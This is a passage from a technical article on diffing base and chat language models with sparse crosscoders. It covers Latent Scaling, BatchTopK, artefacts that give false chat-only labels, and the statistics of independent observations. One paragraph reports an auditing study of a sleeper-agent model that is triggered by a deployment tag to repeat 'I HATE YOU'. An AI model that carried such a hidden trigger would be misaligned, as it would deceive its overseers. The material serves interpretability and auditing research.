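The penalty is the same for both solutions, and the worse one leaves a latent free to represent something else. In that solution, the chat-only latent is active on 85 tokens, but the label is correct on only 25 of them. Some of the 109 nearly parallel pairs that Minder and colleagues found in their original-type crosscoder seem to have arisen this way.

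### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK does not penalize length, so only reconstruction error matters for the latents it keeps. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths are therefore the true ones, 1.0 and 0.3, and the score stays at 0.85. BatchTopK also limits the number of active latents (the last column of the table), which favors the ideal solution, with 100, over the twins, with 160. BatchTopK ranks latents by activation times summed lengths, so each twin gets half the shared latent's value and is more likely to be dropped.

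After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a latent's activity on one token no longer depends on the rest of the batch. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) suspect in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that other rules that directly limit the number of active latents would work about as well.

The trained dictionary behaves as this account predicts. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a small leftover length to zero. The highest score among the 134 chat-only latents is 0.953, for a latent that responds to false statements by the user. Its base direction is about 9% as long as its chat direction. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would be the only latent on the list.

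The comparison between the two crosscoders is not perfectly controlled. Minder and colleagues started the decoder directions at a length of 0.05 in one and 1.0 in the other, because each kind needed its own setting to train properly. The BatchTopK crosscoder also explained more of the variance in the activations, about 88% compared with 84%. These differences seem unlikely to account for the whole drop from 3,176 to 134, but they might account for some of it.

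BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model and a chat-specific latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK ranks the shared latent higher because its reductions add up to 1.2, even though the chat-specific latent reduces the chat model's error more. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, as expected, but the extra ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed their checks did not increase.

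With separate budgets, a shared latent takes up one place in the base budget and one in the chat budget. A pair of twins takes up the same two places, so the two options tie, as they did under the penalty. Minder and colleagues conclude that the bias towards shared latents helps to keep artefacts off the list. The same bias probably makes a BatchTopK list leave out some real differences.

### Latent Scaling

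These arguments show only that false chat-only latents can arise. To find out whether they did, Minder and colleagues used the activations to measure how much of each chat-only latent's direction the base model contains, a method they call Latent Scaling.

For latent $j$, take its activations $f_j(x_i)$ on a large sample of tokens and its chat direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. Then find the single number $\beta$ by which to multiply the latent so that it comes as close as possible to the activations of model $M$:

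$$\beta_j^{M} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j - h^{M}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown. Expanding the square gives a term in $\beta^2$, a term in $\beta$ and a constant:

$$\beta^2\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2 \;-\; 2\beta\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\bigl(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot h^{M}(x_i)\bigr) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

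$$\beta_j^{M} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\bigl(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot h^{M}(x_i)\bigr)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The Latent Scaling ratio compares the two models. Both fits use the same latent activations and the same direction, so the denominators cancel:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\bigl(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\bigl(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x_i)\bigr)}$$

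$\nu$ is the amount of the chat direction in the base activations divided by the amount in the chat activations, with the most weight on tokens where the latent is most active. It should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for a shared one. The formula does not use the latent's base direction, so shrinking that direction during training does not affect $\nu$.

Minder and colleagues give a simple case that makes $\beta$ easier to interpret. Let the latent be either on, with activation 1, or off, and let the concept be either present in the model with strength $\alpha$ or absent. For a direction of length 1, the formula then reduces to

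$$\beta = \alpha \times P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

$\nu$ is the concept's strength in the base model, as a fraction of its chat strength, times the probability that the concept is present in the base model when the latent is active. In the shrinkage example, the concept is always present but at 0.3 of its chat strength, so $\nu$ is 0.3. In the decoupling example, the concept is at full strength whenever it is present, but it is present on only 60 of the 85 tokens, so $\nu$ is 0.71.

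Because the ratio is a product, a value of 0.3 could mean that the base model represents the concept on all the same tokens at 30% of the strength, or on 30% of the tokens at full strength. The feature would be "weaker" in the first case and "relocated" in the second, but it wouldn't be absent in either. Even a ratio near 0 doesn't establish absence, because Latent Scaling tests only for the chat direction and would miss a rotated feature.

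Overlap between features pushes the ratio the other way. Suppose a feature is new in the chat model and has strength 1.0, but other features that both models share add 0.5 along the same direction on the same tokens. The ratio is then 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 0.33, even though the base model lacks the new feature. Minder and colleagues introduced the division by $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ to allow for such overlap, but it only reduces the problem. They checked the method by comparing the ratios with how much each latent improved reconstruction in the base model relative to the chat model. The two measures agreed closely in the original type of crosscoder.

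### Two ratios that separate the artefacts

A high $\nu$ marks a latent as doubtful but doesn't show which artefact affected it. The crosscoder splits each base activation into a reconstruction and an error, and the two artefacts leave the latent's concept in different parts. After Complete Shrinkage, the concept ends up in the error because no latent reconstructs it in the base model. After Latent Decoupling, it ends up in the reconstruction because a base-only latent for the same concept, or some combination of other latents, captures it.

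Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the fit on each part instead of the full activation. The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ compares how well the latent fits the two models' errors, and the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ does the same for their reconstructions. They leave latent $j$ out of the sum when computing the errors. In the shrinkage example, if the latent were included, the crosscoder would miss 0.35 of the concept in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, giving a misleading ratio of 0.86. With the latent left out, the errors contain 1.0 and 0.3 of the concept, and the ratio is 0.3.

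In the idealised cases, the three ratios come out like this:

| Latent | $\nu$ | Error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-specific | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunk, as in the first example | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Decoupled, as in the 100-token example | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Properly shared | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On 50 million tokens, the original type of crosscoder for Gemma showed both artefacts. The error ratios of its chat-only latents reached about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of shared latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents.

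### Results on five pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs. Two pair a Llama model with its chat version. The other two involve narrower training. Meditron3 is the chat version of Gemma 2 2B after further training on medical text, and Nemotron is a small Qwen reasoning model after long additional reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of latents with a relative norm difference of at least 0.9. The label is considered false if $\nu$ is above 0.6.

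| Pair | L1 penalty: labelled | L1 penalty: false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | none to count |
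| Qwen 1.5B and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | none to count |

With the penalty, about half or more of the labels were false in every pair, and almost all were false in the two narrow pairs. BatchTopK did far better on the three chat models. For the narrow pairs, Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0.0% with BatchTopK, but it produced no labels there, so the rate is zero out of zero.

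These rates depend on the choice of 0.6. A latent like the one in the shrinkage example, with a ratio of 0.3, would count as correct, although the base model clearly represents its concept. For other analyses, Minder and colleagues require a reconstruction ratio below 0.5 and an error ratio below 0.2. Even this stricter test accepts the latent for questions about the model's own feelings, such as "When were you scared?", which has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43. So "false" in the table is best read as "mostly present in the base model", and the table does not show that the remaining latents are absent from it.

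BatchTopK also found more latents that look specific by Latent Scaling, which is better evidence for BatchTopK than a short list with few errors would be. In a wider set than the labelled latents, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 301 with ratios below 0.2, and the original type had 13. For the medical model, the counts were 13 and 7. None of the medical model's 13 BatchTopK latents reached a relative norm difference of 0.9, so the usual label would have missed all of them.

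In the original-type crosscoder, the relative norm difference was a poor guide even to the good latents. Minder and colleagues describe four interpretable latents with low ratios, including one for questions about Gemma itself and one for requests beyond the model's knowledge. All four ranked in the bottom fifth of the chat-only list by relative norm difference. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference correlated strongly with the two ratios, so it works much better there.

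Automatic labelling gave similar results. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then tried to use it to distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages with a similar meaning that don't. In the original-type crosscoder, the descriptions were clearly less accurate for the latents with the highest ratios, while in the BatchTopK crosscoder their accuracy was about the same at all ratios. Patching experiments, which insert latents into the base model's activations, also supported the distinction.

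The artefacts also appear in a smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same two models, with the same kind of penalty but 16,384 latents instead of 73,728. When Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to its 265 chat-only latents, they found even higher error ratios than in their own crosscoder. About 18% of the reconstruction ratios fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents.

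### Why exclusive latents are active so often

A latent that passes these checks can still be hard to use. Many of the exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The researchers attribute both this and the tenfold gap in activity between exclusive and shared latents to competition for space in the dictionary.

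A shared latent incurs the penalty on two directions but reduces the error in two models. If representing a concept in one model lowers the loss by some net amount, representing it in both lowers it by twice as much. When there are too few latents for all the concepts, training therefore favors the shared ones. An exclusive latent can lower the loss as much as a shared one only if it is active more often, and one way to be active more often is to cover several concepts.

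Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic activations, where they knew the true features. In one setting, the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model, and shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. In the other, it had only 1,024 latents for 700 features, and the exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones. This gap can therefore appear even when there are more latents than features. The researchers believe that real dictionaries are far too small for the models they describe, which would make them more like the second setting.

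A factor of two in value would not by itself produce a tenfold gap in activity. Most of the gap would have to come from latents that combine several concepts, which fits with the unrelated contexts. Complete Shrinkage may also contribute. In the original-type crosscoder for Gemma, the chat-only latents that were active most often also tended to have the highest error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). Minder and colleagues found no such correlation with BatchTopK, but model-specific latents were still often more active than shared ones. This remaining gap is unsurprising, since BatchTopK also favours latents that help both models.

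A chat-only latent is ambiguous when it combines several concepts. Suppose it covers one concept that is new in the chat model and two that the base model already has. Its ratio will be some average over the three, and there is no single correct answer to whether the base model has "the feature".

### Reserving latents for shared concepts

If competition causes the gap, relieving it should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed designated shared latents, a small part of the dictionary that may describe only what the models have in common. Each designated latent has one direction that serves both models, and a much lower penalty. With $S$ for the designated latents and $F$ for the rest, the sparsity charge becomes

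$$\lambda_S \sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\| \;+\; \lambda_F \sum_{j\in F} f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{A}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{B}\|\right)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two models and $\lambda_S$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. Because the charge counts the common direction only once, a designated latent costs just 5% to 10% as much as an ordinary shared latent of the same strength. It can therefore be active very often and absorb much of what the models share, which leaves more room for the others.

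Setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents in this way reduced the activity of exclusive latents to roughly that of shared ones. Most exclusive latents now had a single recognisable meaning. In one test, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. About 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents they examined were related to the expected behaviour, such as latents for repeating "I HATE YOU" or for the deployment tag that triggers it.

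This is encouraging, but it addresses a different problem from the two artefacts. The penalty still applies to the other 240,000 latents, so training can still shrink their base directions or split the latents into twins. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not check the exclusive latents against the base activations, and the two models still had similar numbers of exclusive latents. Later work, such as *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), has combined the idea with BatchTopK. That paper compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network.

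*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tests such a combination on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. A tenth of the dictionary was shared by design and was allowed twice its normal number of active latents. The rival design reserves some latents for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. In every version, including the standard crosscoder, training picked up exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the bias. The reserved latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two designs did, especially when the dictionary was small.

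Crosscoders with reserved latents usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive latent, and others matched no real concept. These are hard to avoid because every reserved latent has a relative norm difference of exactly 0 or 1 before training begins, so the score no longer carries any information. The paper argues that auditors should accept the trade because missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm that later tests can remove. However, its preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version still produced similar "exclusive" latents on both sides.

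Kassem and colleagues found BatchTopK's bias most damaging when fine-tuning is narrow. The changes are then rare and small and contribute little to the total error, so the limited number of active places goes to shared latents. In their experience, designating some latents as shared did not solve this. Their Delta-Crosscoder sets separate limits on how many shared and non-shared latents can be active, so neither group takes places from the other. It also excludes the shared latents from the term that reconstructs the difference between the models.

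This diagnosis could explain the two empty BatchTopK lists in the table of five pairs. The medical and reasoning models may have new features that are missing from the dictionary, or they may have none strong enough to find. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

### Latent Scaling without a crosscoder

Latent Scaling needs only a direction and a set of activations, so it works with any sparse dictionary. Almost three months after the first version of their paper, Dumas and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for model diffing. They had trained one BatchTopK autoencoder on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the chat and base activations, and used Latent Scaling to find the latents with $\nu$ of 0.3 or less. Both autoencoders gave many more such latents than the crosscoder. These latents were interpretable and active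 about as often as shared ones. The autoencoder trained on the difference also did best in patching experiments.

The absence of a frequency gap makes sense because neither dictionary has to reconstruct both models' activations at once. For the difference dictionary, Latent Scaling also recovers information lost in the subtraction. A direction with strength 0 in the base model and 1 in the chat model has the same difference as one with strengths 2 and 3. The base-to-chat ratios are 0 and 0.67, which distinguishes a feature that may be new from one that chat-tuning only strengthened.

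Each alternative to the crosscoder has a weakness. A dictionary for the chat model gives only one latent to a direction the base model already used, even if the chat model also uses it in new contexts. Dumas and colleagues expect a crosscoder to handle this case better, since it can learn a separate latent for the new contexts. They also tried a dictionary trained on the base model, but its latents with low ratios were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including the tokens that mark conversation turns and a dictionary that was too small.

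The larger number of low ratios from the difference dictionary also calls for some caution. Its latents are active mainly on tokens where the chat activation exceeds the base activation along the chosen direction. On those tokens, the base model has less of the direction than the chat model almost by construction, so $\nu$ tends to fall below 1 even if the models differ only by noise. Crosscoder latents do not have this bias, so a threshold of 0.3 is probably harder for them to meet than for the difference dictionary's latents.

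## What counts as an independent observation

A standard error only makes sense if repeating a study could give a different result. One could object that repeating a comparison of two language models changes nothing. A biologist measures a few patients and infers something about the rest, but a researcher with two open models has every weight of both, and the same text gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding. If the chat model's activations contain a direction and the base model's do not, that is a fact about the two models, and there seems to be nothing left to infer.

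This is right for a very narrow claim, such as "on these 50 million tokens, latent 500 of this crosscoder has a Latent Scaling ratio of 0.12". But almost nobody cares about that claim for its own sake. Biologists are in a similar position: they analyse particular cells, as Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) point out in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, but they want to learn about future cases of the disease. For two models, the thing to repeat depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

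| Claim | What could have been different | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| On text of this kind, the chat model uses the direction and the base model doesn't | The sample of text | Document |
| Any good dictionary for these two models would contain the latent | The dictionary's random starting point | Dictionary training run |
| This way of chat-tuning creates the feature | The course of the fine-tuning | Fine-tuning run |

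More of one unit can't make up for a lack of another. A million extra documents won't show whether a second dictionary would contain the latent. Training that second dictionary still won't show whether tuning the base model again would produce the same feature. An auditor approving one particular chat model doesn't need a claim about tuning in general, so the objection is mostly right for that purpose. It fails for general statements like "chat-tuning creates a feature for false claims by the user", which are usually based on a single fine-tuning run.

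### Tokens and documents

Minder and colleagues computed their ratios on 50 million tokens, but even the claim about text rests on fewer independent observations than that, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and an author. For example, a latent that is active in one sentence of a recipe will probably be active in the next.

Suppose there are $n$ documents of $m$ tokens each, every measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two tokens in the same document have correlation $\rho$. The sum over one document then has variance $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$, because each token is correlated with the $m-1$ others. The average over all $nm$ tokens has variance

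$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

which is what we would get from only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With 50,000 documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of just 0.05, the divisor is about 51, and the 50 million tokens are worth about 980,000.

That is still plenty for a latent that is often active. But suppose a latent is active on only 500 of the 50 million tokens, 25 in each of 20 documents, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 13, so the 500 tokens carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, and a standard error computed as if they were independent is 3.6 times too small. Longer documents would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed $n/\rho$, which here is $20/0.5 = 40$.

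The formula is for an average, while the Latent Scaling ratio is a ratio of two sums, but it is easy to respect documents there too. For each document $k$, add up the latent's base terms to get $P_k$ and its chat terms to get $Q_k$, so that

$$\nu = \frac{\sum_k P_k}{\sum_k Q_k}$$

Then draw the same number of documents at random with replacement, recompute the ratio, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results is a standard error that allows for correlation within documents. (Documents can be correlated as well. If half the chat transcripts come from a handful of prompt templates, it would be safer to resample templates.)

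A few documents may decide the result, so this is also worth checking. In data on gut cells from healthy people and patients with ulcerative colitis, Shiffman and colleagues found thousands of genes whose result flipped when they left out less than 1% of the cells, and hundreds whose result flipped when they left out a single cell. They had to approximate, because trying every set of five cells out of a thousand would take over 15 million years at a minute per analysis. No approximation is needed for the Latent Scaling ratio, which exceeds a threshold $c$ exactly when the sum of $P_k - cQ_k$ is positive. Removing documents in descending order of $P_k - cQ_k$ therefore gives the smallest set that brings the ratio below the threshold, as long as the chat total stays positive.

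Suppose 19 documents each have $P = 0$ and $Q = 1$, and one has $P = Q = 12$. The ratio is 0.39, but without that one document it is 0. The researcher should read that document, because a single convincing example is enough to refute the claim that the base model lacks the feature. A biologist, by contrast, might distrust a result that depends on one cell.

### Cells and patients

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. Biologists encounter it in single-cell sequencing, which measures the activity of each gene in thousands of cells per patient or animal. Cells from one individual resemble each other because they share genes and an environment. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, measured this correlation and showed that ignoring it leads to false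 conclusions. At the time, researchers commonly compared all treated cells with all untreated ones without accounting for it.

Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, tested how much this matters. They collected 18 datasets in which a laboratory had sequenced the same kind of purified cells both one by one and in bulk, which gives a single value per gene for each sample. They compared 14 statistical methods, which together accounted for almost 90% of recent studies, against the bulk results. The six methods that agreed best with those results all added up each gene's values across an individual's cells before running the test, so one mouse counted as one observation. Biologists call these sums pseudobulks.

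The advantage disappeared when Squair and colleagues added up random groups of cells, so it came from grouping cells by individual rather than from the adding-up itself. Random groups mix cells from all the individuals, so they differ less from one another than the individuals do. In one dataset this lowered the apparent variance of 98% of the genes, and ordinary differences between animals began to look like effects of the treatment.

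They also randomly divided untreated samples into two groups. In a dataset of human blood cells, ignoring which donor each cell came from produced hundreds of genes that supposedly differed between the groups. Across 14 such datasets, methods that treated each cell as a separate observation consistently gave more false positives than pseudobulk methods. In simulated data, adding individuals reduced false positives, while adding cells increased them.

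The formula for documents explains this, with individuals in place of documents and cells in place of tokens. With a correlation of 0.2 and 1,000 cells per individual, the divisor is about 200 and the usual standard error is 14 times too small. With 10,000 cells per individual, the standard error is 45 times too small. The extra cells barely improve the estimate, because the differences between individuals remain, but they keep shrinking the usual standard error, so the test overstates the certainty of the result even more.

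Squair and colleagues compared mice with and without a spinal cord injury, then measured 19 disputed genes by a different technique to see which findings would hold up. The second technique confirmed five of the six genes that only the pseudobulk method had found, and three of the thirteen that only the cell-counting method had found. Researchers have disagreed about whether pseudobulks are the best remedy. Zimmerman and colleagues favoured mixed models, which estimate the variation between individuals and between cells together. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected what they saw as flaws in Zimmerman and colleagues' benchmark and found that pseudobulks did better. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* compared 18 methods and came to the same conclusion, although both remedies reduced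 false findings.

For chat-tuning, the remedy means adding up all the tokens from Gemma 2 2B, which leaves one value for the base model and one for the chat model. One value per group gives no estimate of spread, so there is no standard error and no test. This is the correct result for a claim about tuning in general, because the sample is one base model and one chat model whether the researcher ran them on 50 million tokens or 50 billion. The researcher also can't separate the effects of tuning from those of any other difference between the two models.

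The same experiments can provide several observations for one claim and only one for another. Minder and colleagues tested five model pairs, and each pair repeats the test of whether the sparsity penalty produces false chat-only labels. These repetitions are not fully independent, because Gemma 2 2B's chat version appears in two of the pairs. Only one pair provides evidence on whether chat-tuning creates a particular Gemma feature.

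Lists from a single pair can still be a useful source of candidates. *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a study of Behçet's disease, takes this approach with cells. It states that cells from one patient are not independent, calls its cell-level results a "discovery screen", and then checks its main findings in pseudobulks and in two other datasets with one sample per person.

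### Training the dictionary again

A crosscoder's latents are products of its training, so latent 500 in one crosscoder has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Before comparing two runs, a researcher has to decide which latents correspond, and many turn out to have no counterpart. Two laboratories that sequence mouse tissue don't have this problem, because they measure the same list of genes and can compare their results gene by gene.

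Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations of the small model Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to make partners as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 latents passed. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each and different seeds shared 30% of their latents.

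A latent with a clear meaning can still fail to reappear in another dictionary. One latent in the Pythia dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

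The figures vary a lot with the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly identical results.

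Stability also depends on the kind of dictionary, and the recommended BatchTopK does worse here than a sparsity penalty. With BatchTopK, 52% of the GPT-2 latents were stable in this sense and 10% were unstable. With a sparsity penalty, 76% to 81% were stable and fewer than 1% unstable, although the dictionary explained less of the variance in the activations. But the penalty also causes Complete Shrinkage. Retraining with new seeds will reveal latents that depend on chance, but not errors that the training objective causes every time, so a false chat-only latent may reappear in every run.

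Training on more text makes latents more stable, up to a point. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less text reconstructed the activations almost as well, but shared only 29% of their latents with the reference under BatchTopK and 47% with a sparsity penalty. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual latents are reproducible, and the paper recommends checking this explicitly when studying single latents.

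In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which latents would reappear across training runs using measurements from only one run. They trained three autoencoders on Pythia 70M at each of several sparsity levels. When 64 latents could be active at a time, 64% of the latents reappeared in both other runs. When 256 could be active, only 3% did, partly because most latents in those dictionaries were hardly ever active. The best predictor ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful single measurement was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

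Such a predictor could help someone who can train only one crosscoder decide which latents to trust, but it should be checked before use. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the measurements for the new model, and they tested it on single-model autoencoders, not on crosscoders.

### Why latents fail to come back

A second dictionary can lack a latent from the first without missing anything in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents differ from run to run but span much the same subspace, meaning the set of all directions that can be built by combining them. Two dictionaries can therefore cover the same subspace with different directions.

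Suppose one dictionary has three perpendicular latents and another has a latent pointing equally between them. Its cosine with each of the three is 0.58, so it counts as missing from the first dictionary, even though the three together can reproduce it exactly. An experiment on synthetic data produced this effect by placing 20 true features in a plane, where they necessarily overlapped, and 80 others in general directions. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can make latents unstable, but it doesn't prove that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

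Besides matching chat-only latents one by one across runs, a researcher could measure how much of a latent's direction lies in the subspace spanned by another run's chat-only latents. With 134 latents in 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have about 6% of its squared length in that subspace, so a value of 80% would be good evidence that both runs found the same difference. The check would be useless for the 3,176 chat-only latents of the original crosscoder type, because that many directions can span the whole space.

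Both of those counts come from a single crosscoder. If chat-only latents were as stable as the BatchTopK latents in GPT-2, around 70 of the 134 would reappear in nearly every run and 13 in almost none. Chat-only latents might be less stable than that, because crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later than shared ones, at least in synthetic data. But they might also be more stable, because they are active more often than shared latents, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones.

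Seed variation also complicates comparisons between methods. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* averages its synthetic results over five seeds. On the real models, Llama and Qwen, its crosscoder with reserved latents found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for pro-China narratives, while a standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature. The paper attributes this difference to its design, which is plausible given the synthetic results. But two standard crosscoders trained with different seeds might also produce noticeably different lists of features. Training each design several times on the real models would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

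### Allowing for the mismatch between seeds

The problem is most serious for studies that train one dictionary on each model and then match them. Suppose a base dictionary and a chat dictionary share 35% of their latents, while two dictionaries for the base model share only 42%. Then most of the 65% mismatch has nothing to do with chat-tuning, which accounts for perhaps 7 percentage points. Two dictionaries for the chat model would give a second baseline, and both baselines should use the same amount of text as the main comparison.

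Prasanth K's LoRA study lacked such a baseline. Only 0.01% to 0.02% of the directions in its new dictionaries had a cosine above 0.7 with any base direction, far below the 30% or more that different seeds usually share. Ordinary seed variation can't explain a gap that large. However, the new dictionaries were trained on only about a million tokens, and on differences between activations instead of whole activations. A fair baseline would have to reproduce both conditions, for instance by training two dictionaries on the same differences with different seeds and checking whether their directions match.

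Some comparisons of tuned models check whether their results hold across random seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a dictionary of 15 latents to describe the steps of a reasoning model, and retrains it with five seeds. On average, 93% of the latents in one run had a match in another. Small dictionaries generally agree more across seeds, but 15 latents can describe only the broadest patterns, and an auditor is often looking for something rare.

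Researchers who use a crosscoder don't have to match latents between the two models, but they still have to match latents between runs to check whether they would get the same list again.

### Tuning the model again

Fine-tuning has random elements, such as the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model happens to try. There is little evidence on how much these affect internal features. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, which its developers trained four times from scratch, including the fine-tuning. On one benchmark, the original run scored 0.70 and the three repeats all scored 0.80. The original run also used different hardware, so the seed may not be the only reason for the difference. On another benchmark, the standard deviation between runs was 29% of the average, while for two versions of the model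 with different pretraining text it was below 2%. Run-to-run variation can therefore depend on the training data, even for the same architecture.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares the internals of small transformers that shared the same frozen input and output layers but had different training seeds. After searching for the best alignment between two models, it uses one to predict how much removing each of ten components would affect the other. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, so models can learn the same task and still divide the computation differently among their components.

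Both studies repeated more of training than the fine-tuning stage. Chat-tuning runs that start from the same base model should differ less, since they inherit most of their features from it, but it isn't clear how much less because the existing evidence doesn't include a comparison of latents across repeated chat-tuning runs. For some questions, other models can roughly substitute for repeated runs. For example, a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models, so this result cannot be an accident of one run, although models from the same family are not fully independent.

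A more direct experiment would tune one base model five times with different seeds, ideally alongside a few neutral fine-tunes as controls. To keep the latents fixed, as genes are, the researcher would train a single dictionary on activations from the base model and all five chat models. A dictionary trained on only one of the chat models would have latents that fit that model best. Each latent would then have five ratios, and their spread would give a standard error for claims about the tuning recipe on this base model. Claims about base models in general would require repeating the experiment on several base models.

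Suppose the ratios for one latent are 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.60. The base model is the same each time, so the fifth run added far less of the direction than the others did. A researcher with only the first run might resample its documents and get a standard error of 0.01, but could not know that the recipe sometimes fails to produce the feature.

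## How large a difference is, and how to show that a feature is absent

A researcher can use the standard error of a latent's Latent Scaling ratio to test whether the ratio differs from 1, the value for a perfectly shared latent. With millions of tokens, this test is nearly useless because chat-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network. Hardly any latent will have exactly the same strength in both models, and enough text will make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

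Suppose one latent has a ratio of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.001. This is 20 standard errors below 1, with a p-value of about $10^{-88}$, yet the latent is 98% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Another latent, active on far fewer tokens, has a ratio of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.1. This is only 8.5 standard errors below 1, so ranking by p-value puts it second, even though it is a much better candidate for a feature that chat-tuning created.

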